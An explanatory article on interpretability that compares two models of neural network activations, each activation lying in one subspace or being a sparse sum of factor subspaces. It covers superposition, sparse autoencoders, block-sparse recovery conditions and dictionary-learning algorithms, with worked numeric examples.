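# One subspace per data point or a sum of several: two models of neural network activations

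## What is the difference between lying in one subspace and being a sum from several?

A neural network that processes text turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for the token. Networks that process images do the same for small patches of the image. The vector a layer computes for one token or patch is called an activation. In the Qwen language models that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers, an activation has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers.

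Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network's activations encode. The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves, so researchers collect many activations and look for structure among them. What they find depends partly on the structure they assume. In the one-subspace model, each activation lies in exactly one of a collection of low-dimensional subspaces, so the natural method is to cluster activations by subspace. In the sum model, each activation is the sum of contributions from a few subspaces, and the natural method is to decompose each activation into those contributions.

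A subspace is a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin. Adding two vectors in a subspace, or rescaling one, gives another vector in the same subspace. Two coordinates are enough to locate any point on a plane, even if the plane is in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

A factor is one part of what an activation encodes, such as the day of the week. When the factor is present, it adds a vector to the activation, and its factor subspace contains every vector it can add. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional subspace can contain it if the plane passes through the origin. Otherwise, the subspace needs three dimensions.

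### The two equations

The one-subspace model generates an activation x like this:

x = U_l z + ε

Here each data point has a single label l, which picks one subspace from the collection. The columns of the matrix U_l span that subspace, z holds the point's coordinates within it, and ε is noise. Some versions also give each subspace its own centre, so the flat pieces need not pass through the origin.

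The sum model replaces the label with a set:

x = Σ_{g∈S} D_g z_g + ε

S is the support pattern, the set of factors active in this data point. For each active factor g, the columns of D_g span its factor subspace, and z_g gives the position of its contribution within that subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) writes this equation with row vectors and requires S to be small compared with the total number of factors. Without that requirement, the model would rule out almost nothing, since any vector can be written as a sum. Recovering the parts of x means finding which factors are active and where each contribution lies in its subspace. If S never holds more than one factor, the equation reduces to the one-subspace model.

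The label l places each token in exactly one subspace, such as the French subspace or the computer-code subspace. The set S allows several subspaces to contribute to the same token, which can be a noun, be plural, stand third in its sentence and belong to a legal text.

Some features of language exclude one another and others occur together, and the sum model can represent both relations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes groups of features in which members of the same group exclude one another (if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob), while features from different groups occur together freely. Huang and Hahn trained a toy network to compress 40 such features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. Features from the same group overlapped in a shared subspace, and the two groups' subspaces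 were orthogonal (at right angles). Each activation is therefore a sum of one value from each group, whereas the one-subspace model assigns the whole activation to a single subspace.

Engels and colleagues use the same two relations to decide whether a multi-dimensional feature is a single unit. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts. Dog breeds, with a separate direction for each breed, are an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible and is the natural candidate for a single factor.

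### An example in four dimensions

Let plane A be the points in four-dimensional space whose last two coordinates are zero, and plane B the points whose first two are zero. The point (3,4,0,0) lies in A and the point (0,0,1,2) lies in B. The one-subspace model fits both points without error, labeling the first A and the second B.

Now take a data point in which both factors are present, with the same contributions as before:

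(3,4,0,0) + (0,0,1,2) = (3,4,1,2)

This point lies in neither plane. The nearest point of A is (3,4,0,0), at a distance of √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. The nearest point of B is (0,0,1,2), at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. An algorithm that must assign the point to one of the two planes will choose A and treat the whole contribution from B, (0,0,1,2), as noise.

The fit may still look acceptable. The squared length of (3,4,1,2) is 30, and its projection onto A accounts for 25 of that, or 83%. The missing 17% is the entire contribution from B. With these planes, the label depends on which contribution is longer, so if A's contribution were ten times smaller, the label would switch to B even though the same two factors were present.

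The set of all points that arise by adding a point of A to a point of B is the Minkowski sum of A and B:

A + B = {a + b : a in A, b in B}

The one-subspace model places data in the union of A and B, two planes that meet at the origin. The sum model places data in the Minkowski sum A + B, which is the entire four-dimensional space. The one-subspace model could cover these sums if A + B were added to the collection as another subspace with its own label, but it would then need a label for every support pattern.

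Minkowski sums are also defined for sets that are not flat. Suppose factor A can only contribute points on the circle of radius 5, such as (3,4), and factor B can only contribute multiples of (1,2) between zero and one. Their Minkowski sum is the surface of a cylinder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) states the sum model in this general form. Each active factor contributes a point from a manifold, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue, and the activation lies in the Minkowski sum of the manifolds. Replacing each manifold with the subspace that contains it gives the equation with D_g and z_g.

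### More factors than dimensions

Planes A and B use up the four dimensions exactly. A language model presumably has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, and it can do so only if their directions or subspaces overlap, which is called superposition. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, superposition arises when the dimensions of the factor subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the whole space.

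Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in small networks trained to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, the networks stored extra ones along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. If few features are active at once, the interference stays small and a nonlinear step can filter much of it out.

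Overlap also creates ambiguity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It places red, green and blue directions at 120-degree angles in a plane and represents each colour as the sum of these directions, weighted by the amount of each primary. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) then land on the same point. If every colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, salmon is excluded and each point represents only one colour.

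Sparsity does not always determine which factors are active. If we add a third plane C, containing all points of the form (p,q,p,q), to the four-dimensional example, the point (3,4,1,2) can be split in three ways: (3,4,0,0) from A plus (0,0,1,2) from B, (2,2,0,0) from A plus (1,2,1,2) from C, or (0,0,−2,−2) from B plus (3,4,3,4) from C. Each uses only two active factors, and the point alone does not determine which is right, because any two of these planes span the whole space. With hundreds of planes in a hundred dimensions, two active planes span only four dimensions, and this ambiguity disappears for planes in general position. Sparsity helps when the dimensions of the *active* factors add up to much less than the dimension of the space, even if the total over all factors is very large. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear representations can store an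 exponential number of features, and that linear readouts can still access an exponential number.

### Why transformers might produce sums

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely heavily on addition. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the residual stream after layer L as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to L. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's vector separately. The output of an attention block is itself a sum over its attention heads, which work in parallel. In a model with 36 layers, the final residual stream is therefore a sum of 73 terms,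 even when each attention block is counted as one term.

*How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) sorts the same kind of terms into four groups: the input embedding, the accumulated attention outputs, the accumulated feed-forward outputs and the accumulated biases. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the mixing as a reason to decompose the outputs of heads and feed-forward blocks one by one, before they are added together in the residual stream.

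This argument is weaker than it looks, because the terms in the architecture's sum over blocks are not factors. All 73 terms are present for every token, so there is no sparse support pattern, and a block's output need not stay in a few dimensions. A single block may write parts of many factors, including factors that other blocks also write to. The architecture makes addition an easy way to combine information, but whether that information comes in low-dimensional parts has to be tested empirically.

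*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) uses averages over many texts and positions to split each activation into four terms: an overall mean, a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on the text, and a remainder. Across several transformers, the position parts traced a low-dimensional curve, often a spiral. The text parts clustered by topic and were nearly orthogonal to the position parts. This is some evidence that a token's activation combines at least a position part and a topic part.

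Any data can be split into means and a remainder, so the split alone is not evidence for the sum model. The evidence depends on whether the parts are orthogonal and how large the remainder is. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this for words and their grammatical classes, testing, for example, whether the representation of "walk" as a verb is just a part for "walk" plus a part for verbs. In six pretrained transformers, the word part and the class part were nearly orthogonal, as the sum model suggests. But there was always a remainder specific to the combination of word and class. This interaction grew from layer to layer and overlapped with the directions of the other two parts.

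The same researchers trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction built in. Even on those languages, networks with a standard nonlinearity developed an interaction. It was small, with a median share of 0.0056 of the representation in the widest networks, but it was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks cannot develop an interaction from additive inputs. A sum of a word part and a class part is therefore an approximation even when the language has no interaction built in, and in the pretrained transformers the approximation gets worse with depth.

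The clearest evidence that networks add up factors from separate subspaces comes from small transformers trained on synthetic data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states jointly, but only 10 to give each process its own subspace. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The five processes also occupied orthogonal subspaces. When the processes were made to depend on one another, so that a network using separate subspaces lost some accuracy, the networks still learned the separate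 subspaces first and added dimensions later. All five processes were active at every token, so these experiments don't show whether networks represent many factors with only a few active at a time.

The sum model remains a hypothesis for real language models. Fel and colleagues call it a hypothesised model, and Bhalla and colleagues decline to claim that neural networks satisfy it. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy results that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as unproven in large language models. The best-known sign of superposition is single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but these can arise without it. Methods that look for superposed features can also return interpretable features where there is no superposition.

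### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool based on the sum model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each of these directions is an atom. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes a coefficient for every atom, and σ sets most coefficients to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. The decoder then sums the atoms (the columns of W_dec), weighted by the remaining coefficients. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active atoms low.

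An SAE restricts the general sum equation to one-dimensional factors with nonnegative coefficients, so each factor subspace shrinks to a ray. The circle of weekdays does not fit on a ray, so an SAE has to spread it over several atoms. Fel and colleagues therefore propose block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), autoencoders that replace single atoms with small learned subspaces.

Current SAEs typically use some tens of atoms per token, up to about 150. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models, have targets of 10 to 150 active atoms and dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes 10 to 20 as small and 60 to 150 as large. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use 50 or 100 atoms out of roughly 32,000 to 128,000, which is at most about 0.3% of the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports averages on encyclopedia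 text of 20.2 active atoms for an SAE on a small Gemma 3 model and 113.9 for one on Gemma 2 9B. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports only that three earlier SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms, averaged fewer than 300 active atoms per token.

The people who train an SAE set these figures, directly or through a target, and a factor with several dimensions can take up several atoms, so the figures are not counts of active factors. They also don't show which of the two models is correct. If the one-subspace model were true and each subspace had 50 dimensions, an SAE could need 50 or more atoms to reconstruct a point.

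Both models are older than transformers. The one-subspace model comes from subspace clustering, which sorts data points by the subspace they lie in, and from mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA), which describe each region of the data by a centre and a few directions of variation. The sum model comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, and from independent subspace analysis, which replaced the single directions of earlier image models with small subspaces. The two lines overlap somewhat, since Bhalla and colleagues count sparse subspace clustering among the predecessors of the SAE.

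## Is a sum of subspaces just a union of many more subspaces?

Formally, yes. The sum A + B in the four-dimensional example is itself a subspace, and the same holds for any number of factors. Let V_g be the factor subspace of factor g. When the factors in a support pattern S are active, the noise-free data point lies in the pattern subspace

V_S = ⊕_{g∈S} V_g

The symbol ⊕ stands for a direct sum, meaning that each point of V_S splits into contributions from the active factor subspaces in only one way. If exactly k of m factors are active at a time, there are

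C(m,k) = m! / (k! (m−k)!)

support patterns. Every data point then lies in one of C(m,k) subspaces, and its label is its support pattern.

*Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) studies, in signal processing, unions in which each subspace is a sum of a few subspaces from a short list. For example, summing ten planes three at a time gives 120 six-dimensional subspaces, all determined by the ten planes. An arbitrary union of 120 subspaces has no such short description. The equivalence between the two models is useful only to a method that exploits this structure.

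### Block-sparse vectors

Eldar and Mishali rewrote the structured union as a system of linear equations. Choose a basis for each factor subspace and put the bases side by side in one wide matrix, D = [D_1 D_2 … D_m]. Stack the coordinates in the same order, z = (z_1, z_2, …, z_m), with z_g = 0 for every inactive factor. Without noise, the sum model becomes

x = Dz

The vector z is block k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its blocks contain a nonzero number. Every number in an active block may be nonzero. For example, with 128 planes and two active factors, z has 256 entries, of which at most four are nonzero, all within two blocks of two. If every factor has one dimension, block sparsity is ordinary sparsity. Choosing a different basis for V_g can change the numbers in block g but not whether the block is zero.

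Fel and colleagues reach the same notion from probability. Suppose each factor is independently active with probability π, and that the coordinates of an active factor are spread evenly over a ball. With Gaussian noise and a known D, the most probable z minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (number of nonzero blocks)

where λ increases with the noise and with the rarity of the factors. The penalty charges once for each active factor, however many coordinates the factor uses. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, so practical methods approximate it.

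### When does a point have only one decomposition?

Assume for now that the factor subspaces are known, and with them D. Eldar and Mishali show that no point has two different block k-sparse decompositions if and only if

Dv ≠ 0 for every nonzero v that is block 2k-sparse

If Dz = Dz′ for two different block k-sparse vectors z and z′, their difference v = z − z′ is a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero blocks and Dv = 0. For the planes A, B and C of the earlier example, no such v exists when k = 1, because any two of the planes meet only at the origin. One does exist when k = 2, because (1,2,0,0) from A plus (0,0,1,2) from B minus (1,2,1,2) from C is zero. This cancellation gave the point (3,4,1,2) several decompositions.

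Uniqueness is not enough when there is noise. If Dv is nonzero but tiny, a little noise can make one support pattern look like another. Eldar and Mishali therefore use a stronger condition, the block restricted isometry property (block RIP). It holds with constant δ_k < 1 if

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

for every block k-sparse z. In plain words, adding up k contributions roughly preserves length, so contributions from different factors cannot nearly cancel. A constant δ_{2k} below 1 guarantees a unique decomposition. If δ_{2k} is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, an efficient convex program finds it: among all z with Dz = x, the true one has the smallest sum of block lengths ‖z_1‖ + … + ‖z_m‖. With bounded noise, a modified program recovers z with an error at most proportional to the noise.

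Block structure makes the condition easier to meet. Eldar and Mishali give a matrix with four rows and six columns, grouped into three blocks of two. The smallest possible constant is 0.866 if two nonzero numbers may appear anywhere in z, but 0.289 if they must share a block. With four nonzero numbers placed freely, no constant below 1 works, and two different vectors z give the same x. Restricting the four numbers to two blocks lowers the constant to 0.966. That is low enough for uniqueness with one active block, but too high for the guarantee on the convex program.

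Computing these constants for a given matrix is NP-hard in general. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, replaced them with quantities that are easy to compute. For blocks of b columns each, the block coherence is

μ_B = max_{g≠h} (1/b) ‖D_gᵀ D_h‖

where the norm is the largest singular value. It measures how closely two different factor subspaces approach each other. The sub-coherence ν is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two columns of the same block. The convex program recovers z, and so does a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the block that best matches the unexplained remainder, if

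kb < ½ (1/μ_B + b − (b−1)ν/μ_B)

With an orthonormal basis in each block, ν is zero and bμ_B is the largest cosine between a direction in one factor subspace and a direction in another. The condition simplifies to a cosine below 1/(2k−1). For four active factors, the cosine must be below 1/7, so any two factor subspaces must be at least about 82 degrees apart. This is demanding, but it could hold in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly orthogonal. The condition is only sufficient, so recovery can succeed even when it fails.

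When the factor subspaces are known, the huge number of patterns adds little to the number of measurements needed to identify the right one. In *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces*, Wimalajeewa, Eldar and Varshney (2013) analysed how many noisy random measurements of a point are needed to identify its pattern subspace. Their bound is the dimension of the pattern subspace plus a term proportional to log(m − k) and inversely proportional to a signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the number of factors therefore adds only a roughly constant number of measurements, although with four active factors it multiplies the number of patterns by about sixteen. Their analysis assumes an ideal decoder that compares all the patterns, which is computationally infeasible for large problems.

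### Ten million clusters

A clustering method has to find the subspaces from the data without being given D. If it treats each pattern subspace as a separate cluster, it has to find them one at a time.

Take m = 128 factors with k = 4 active, the sizes of a synthetic benchmark by Fel and colleagues. There are

C(128,4) = (128 · 127 · 126 · 125) / 24 = 10,668,000

support patterns. If all of them are equally likely, 300,000 samples provide about 0.03 samples per pattern. Around 97% of the samples have a pattern that no other sample shares, so their correct cluster has one member.

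A cluster with one point determines at most a line. If the factor subspaces average 1.86 dimensions, the pattern subspaces average 7.44. Collecting one sample per dimension of every pattern subspace would take about 80 million samples. That is still too few, because any seven points lie in some seven-dimensional subspace. A clustering algorithm needs extra points in each subspace to distinguish a real cluster from an accidental one.

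The individual factors are far better represented. Each is active in 1 of every 32 samples (4/128), which gives about 9,400 samples per factor. That is plenty of evidence about each factor, but grouping the samples by pattern splits it across many clusters. Each factor belongs to 333,375 patterns, so a researcher interested in one factor would have to find and merge the clusters for all of them.

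The following table compares one sample with the rest of the data.

| Factors in common with the given sample | Probability for a random sample | Expected number among 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 263,800 |
| One | 11.6% | 34,900 |
| Two | 0.43% | 1,290 |
| Three | 0.0046% | 14 |
| All four | 0.0000094% | 0.03 |

Two random samples share at least one factor about 12% of the time, and in 96% of those cases they share exactly one. A given sample therefore shares a factor with about 36,000 others in the data. Clustering by pattern relies on samples that have the same full set of factors, and a given sample almost certainly has no such match.

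The gap widens quickly with size. If a network layer had 16,000 factors with 20 active at once, there would be more than 10⁶⁵ possible patterns, so the same one would rarely recur. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat this abundance as part of the purpose of superposition. In their summary, there are far fewer active features than dimensions, far fewer dimensions than features, and far fewer features than patterns, which they call expressivity.

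This assumes that every combination of factors is equally likely. Real factors exclude one another or occur together, so some combinations are much more common than others. If only a few combinations occur, clustering by combination becomes feasible.

### Where the pattern subspaces meet

Pattern subspaces overlap wherever their patterns share a factor. If D satisfies the uniqueness condition, then

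V_S ∩ V_T = V_{S∩T}

for any two patterns S and T of size k. To see why, take a point that lies in both subspaces. It has one decomposition that uses the factors in S and another that uses those in T. Uniqueness forces the two decompositions to be the same, so only factors in both patterns can contribute.

The subspaces of the patterns {1,2,3,4} and {1,5,6,7} therefore intersect exactly in V_1, the subspace of factor 1. The subspaces of {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,5,6} intersect in V_1 ⊕ V_2, and intersecting that with the subspace of a third pattern that contains factor 1 but not factor 2 isolates V_1.

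A cluster label doesn't show which factors a subspace shares with others. The labels for {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,3,5} are as different as any other two, although the subspaces share three of their four factors. This overlap also makes clustering harder, because a sample whose fourth contribution is small lies close to 125 pattern subspaces at once, one for each factor that could have been the fourth. The overlap causes further trouble for methods that cluster points by writing each as a combination of the others.

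### How many patterns are enough?

If the pattern subspaces are known, their intersections can identify the factors. A stricter requirement is that no other set of factors could explain the same data equally well. The theorems on this kind of uniqueness come from dictionary learning, which tries to find both the dictionary and the sparse coefficients from data alone. These theorems treat each factor as a single direction, or atom.

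*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proved that the spans of all k-atom subsets determine a dictionary. Let A be the true dictionary, satisfying the uniqueness condition, and let B be any other dictionary with the same number of atoms. If the span of every k atoms of A is also the span of some k atoms of B, then A and B contain the same atoms, up to order and scale. For example, when k = 2, the plane through atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane through atoms 1 and 3 in the line spanned by atom 1, so a dictionary that produces the same planes must produce the same lines.

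To apply this to data, Hillar and Sommer use the pigeonhole principle. Suppose each true pattern has at least k·C(m,k) samples with suitably varied coefficients. A rival dictionary has only C(m,k) patterns, so at least k of those samples must fall under the same rival pattern. Those k samples span the true pattern's whole subspace, so it must coincide with the rival pattern's subspace. The argument uses k·C(m,k)² samples in total, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ for 128 atoms with four active. With random coefficients, k + 1 samples per pattern are enough with probability one, for a total of about 53 million. These totals are sufficient but not necessary, though both arguments require data from every pattern.

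*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that this requirement is avoidable, because a small selection of patterns can identify the whole dictionary. The main condition, called the singleton intersection property, is that for each atom, the patterns containing it have only that atom in common. Two atoms that always occur together violate this condition, and if their coefficients vary freely, any other two directions in the same plane would fit the data just as well.

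Sixteen atoms arranged in a four-by-four grid meet the condition with just eight patterns, the four rows and the four columns, because each atom is the only one in both its row and its column. These are eight of the 1,820 possible patterns of four atoms. Eight such grids cover 128 atoms with 64 of the 10,668,000 possible four-atom patterns.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow noise, and the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to it. Their result also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. In the grid example, a dictionary with ten surplus atoms would still contain at least 118 of the 128 true ones.

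The number of samples needed is still enormous, however. Each selected pattern needs more than (k−1)·C(m,k) samples, or 32 million here, because the proof has to rule out a rival that spreads those samples over all its patterns. All 64 patterns together would need about two billion. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations, a small fraction of the number needed for the guarantee was usually enough. The theorems show that the factors are identifiable in principle, but not how to find them.

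### Letting each sample belong to several clusters

The algorithms that do find them allow each sample to have several labels. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) forms one cluster for each atom and places each sample in the clusters of its k active atoms. With 128 atoms and k = 4, this gives 128 large clusters instead of 10.7 million tiny ones.

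Their algorithm begins by linking two samples if their inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value. If two samples have no atom in common, their inner product is a sum of k² small terms, one for each pair of atoms. When the coefficients have random signs, these terms mostly cancel, and the total stays small as long as k is well below the square root of the dimension. A common atom contributes a term of size about one or more. The algorithm misses some pairs that share an atom, but with high probability every pair it links does share one.

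We can't tell from a link which atom two samples share. Sample 1 may share one atom with sample 2 and a different one with sample 3. To check whether all three share the same atom, Arora and colleagues count the samples that have links to all three. Suppose there are 128 atoms, with four active in each sample. If the three samples have exactly one atom in common and no other overlap, a random fourth sample shares an atom with each of them about 3.2% of the time. If sample 1 instead shares different atoms with samples 2 and 3, which have none in common, the figure is about 0.5%. Among 300,000 samples, that means roughly 9,500 are linked to all three in the first case and 1,600 in the second, a difference that is easy to detect.

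The algorithm then picks a linked pair and collects every sample that passes the test with that pair. If the pair shares exactly one atom, these samples form the complete cluster for that atom. Pairs that share more atoms produce larger sets, which the algorithm discards. Since every sample in a finished cluster contains the same atom, the direction in which the cluster varies most is close to that atom. The number of samples needed for clustering is proportional to (m/k)² log m, and (m/k)² is only 1,024 in the running example.

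Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, independently developed a similar method. They take the common neighbours of a linked pair and check whether nearly all are linked to one another, as they should be if a single atom connects them. The number of samples they need grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms, but the number of active atoms may grow only like the fourth root of the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions that is 8, compared with 64 for a square-root limit. These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they show how the limits scale but are not usable thresholds.

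The assumption of random signs is restrictive, since the coefficients in a sparse autoencoder, for example, are never negative. Novikov and White (2022) point out in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* that simply subtracting one sample from another makes the coefficients symmetric around zero, although the result can have up to twice as many active atoms.

Novikov and White's own algorithm comes closest to using the union of pattern subspaces directly. Once the number of active atoms exceeds the square root of the dimension, the inner product of two samples no longer reliably shows whether they share an atom. Their algorithm therefore estimates the pattern subspace of each sample before it looks for atoms. For a chosen sample x_j, it computes

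Σ_j = (1/N) Σ_i ⟨x_j, x_i⟩² x_i x_iᵀ

This is a covariance matrix that gives more weight to samples that resemble x_j. Samples that share an atom with x_j get slightly more weight on average, and over many samples these differences accumulate in the directions of the atoms active in x_j. After the algorithm removes the part that matches the ordinary covariance, the leading k eigenvectors approximately span the pattern subspace of x_j. The estimate pools thousands of samples that each share part of x_j's pattern, so no other sample needs to have the whole pattern.

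The algorithm then intersects these subspaces and keeps the intersections that have one dimension. When patterns are large, it has to intersect more than two subspaces at a time. With 2,000 atoms and 100 active, two patterns share five atoms on average and three share only 0.25, so an intersection of three is more likely to have one dimension.

In theory this works for a number of active atoms almost proportional to the dimension M, up to M divided by slightly more than the sixth power of log M. For M = 4,096 that power is about 330,000, which is far larger than M, so the guarantee is of no practical use at the size of current language models. The number of samples needed can also grow like M⁴ in the hardest cases.

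Factors with several dimensions create an ambiguity that single atoms do not. A two-dimensional intersection may be the plane of one factor or contain two one-dimensional factors that happen to be active in both samples. More samples can settle which it is, because two separate factors will eventually occur apart, and another intersection will then contain only one of the two lines.

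## When do the two models agree, and does restricting the tokens help?

The sum model reduces to the one-subspace model when each data point has at most one active factor. Whole activations in a language model are unlikely to meet that condition, but researchers can get closer to it by choosing data on which factors other than the one they are studying have little effect, or by removing those factors' contributions.

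### Agreement with several factors active

Let g be the factor of interest, and collect everything else in a remainder r:

x = D_g z_g + r, with r = Σ_{h≠g} D_h z_h + ε

If the other factors are constant, so that r is the same vector c for every chosen data point, the points lie in c + V_g, the factor subspace shifted by c. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean of the data and finds the directions of greatest variation, so it returns V_g, or at least the part of V_g that the factor uses.

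**The other factors contribute little variation.** The points then lie near c + V_g. A long r does no harm if it barely changes from point to point. If r is uncorrelated with the factor's contribution, the covariances add:

Cov(x) = D_g Cov(z_g) D_gᵀ + Cov(r)

Suppose also that r varies only in directions orthogonal to V_g. PCA then lists the directions of V_g first only if the factor's smallest variance exceeds the largest variance of r. This condition can fail even in a carefully built data set. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. The first principal component carried 19.5% of the variance, nearly all of it from clock time. The weekday circle appeared in the second and third components, which carried 13.5% and 11.5%. A plot of the first two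 components would therefore have shown clock time and only one of the circle's two dimensions.

When only a few support patterns occur, clustering by pattern is feasible, but it returns the pattern subspaces V_S, not the subspaces of the individual factors. For example, if every prompt contains both a time and a day, there is only one pattern, and a perfect clustering puts all the prompts in one cluster.

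**The other factors' subspaces are known.** Let W be the span of all the other factor subspaces and P the projection that removes W. Then

Px = P D_g z_g + Pε

and only factor g is left. This requires V_g to have no direction in common with W, which superposition usually rules out. In the four-dimensional example, planes B and C together span the whole space, so removing both of them removes A as well.

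A researcher who knows V_g can instead project x onto it and accept some interference. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound this interference. Suppose at most s factors are active, no contribution is longer than t, the noise is no longer than η, and the cosine between directions in different factor subspaces is at most μ. Everything other than factor g then adds at most

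(s − 1)μt + η

to the projection. With 20 active factors and μ = 0.05, the other factors could add up to 0.95t, almost as much as the largest contribution factor g can make. That is the worst case, with all the interference pointing the same way. If the factor subspaces meet the recovery condition from the previous section, a cosine below 1/(2s−1), the other factors add less than t/2.

### What choosing tokens removes

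The usual way to hold other factors constant is to choose the text. Take a set of words such as the weekdays, and a set of carrier sentences, each with a slot at the end for one of the words. Write the activation of word w in sentence s as

x_{s,w} = a_s + b_w + i_{s,w}

Here a_s is the part that depends only on the sentence, b_w the part that depends only on the word, and i_{s,w} an interaction specific to the combination. To make the split unique, we require b_w and i_{s,w} to average to zero over the words, and i_{s,w} to average to zero over the sentences of interest as well. In the language models discussed here, a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so a_s covers what the preceding words contribute.

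Selecting every weekday token in a corpus does not remove a_s, which changes with every sentence. Selecting only the word "Monday" holds b_w constant, but a_s + i_{s,w} still varies with topic, position and syntax. Each activation is still a sum, with one fewer varying factor. Three further steps can deal with a_s.

| Step | What remains | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sentence for all words | a constant, plus b_w + i_{s,w} | The interaction is large, so the shape is peculiar to that sentence |
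| Subtract each sentence's mean over the words | b_w + i_{s,w} | Some words are missing from some sentences |
| Average each word over many sentences | a constant, plus b_w and a small average interaction | Different words come from different kinds of sentence |

Subtracting the sentence mean cancels a_s exactly, however large it is. Many sentences can then share one plot, where the interaction appears as scatter around each word's position. Natural text hardly ever contains the same sentence with all seven weekdays, so researchers create the missing versions by swapping the word.

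Averaging reduces the interaction as well. If the interactions in n sentences are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But if each word is averaged over its own set of sentences, the average for word w includes the mean of a_s over the sentences where w occurs, which more data of the same kind does not remove.

### Three weekdays in three sentences

Let the day parts b_w be (2,0,0) for Monday, (−1,1,0) for Wednesday and (−1,−1,0) for Friday. They add up to zero and lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. With no interaction, three carrier sentences give these activations:

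| Sentence | a_s | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop closes on | (1,0,6) | (3,0,6) | (0,1,6) | (0,−1,6) |
| She was born on | (4,3,0) | (6,3,0) | (3,4,0) | (3,2,0) |
| The ferry leaves on | (−2,3,3) | (0,3,3) | (−3,4,3) | (−3,2,3) |

Two different days in the same sentence are at most 3.2 apart, while the same day in two different sentences is at least 5.2 apart. Clustering these nine points by distance would group them by sentence, not by weekday.

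Each row contains the correct triangle of days, but shifted. Subtracting each row's mean makes all three triangles coincide at the values of b_w. Averaging each column gives (3,2,3), (0,3,3) and (0,1,3), which form the same triangle shifted by (1,2,3).

An interaction in the ferry sentence could move Monday by (0,2,0) and each of the other two days by (0,−1,0). After centring, the days in that sentence would be at (2,2,0), (−1,0,0) and (−1,−2,0). It would be impossible to tell from this sentence alone that the triangle is distorted. Averaging the three centred sentences would cut the errors to a third.

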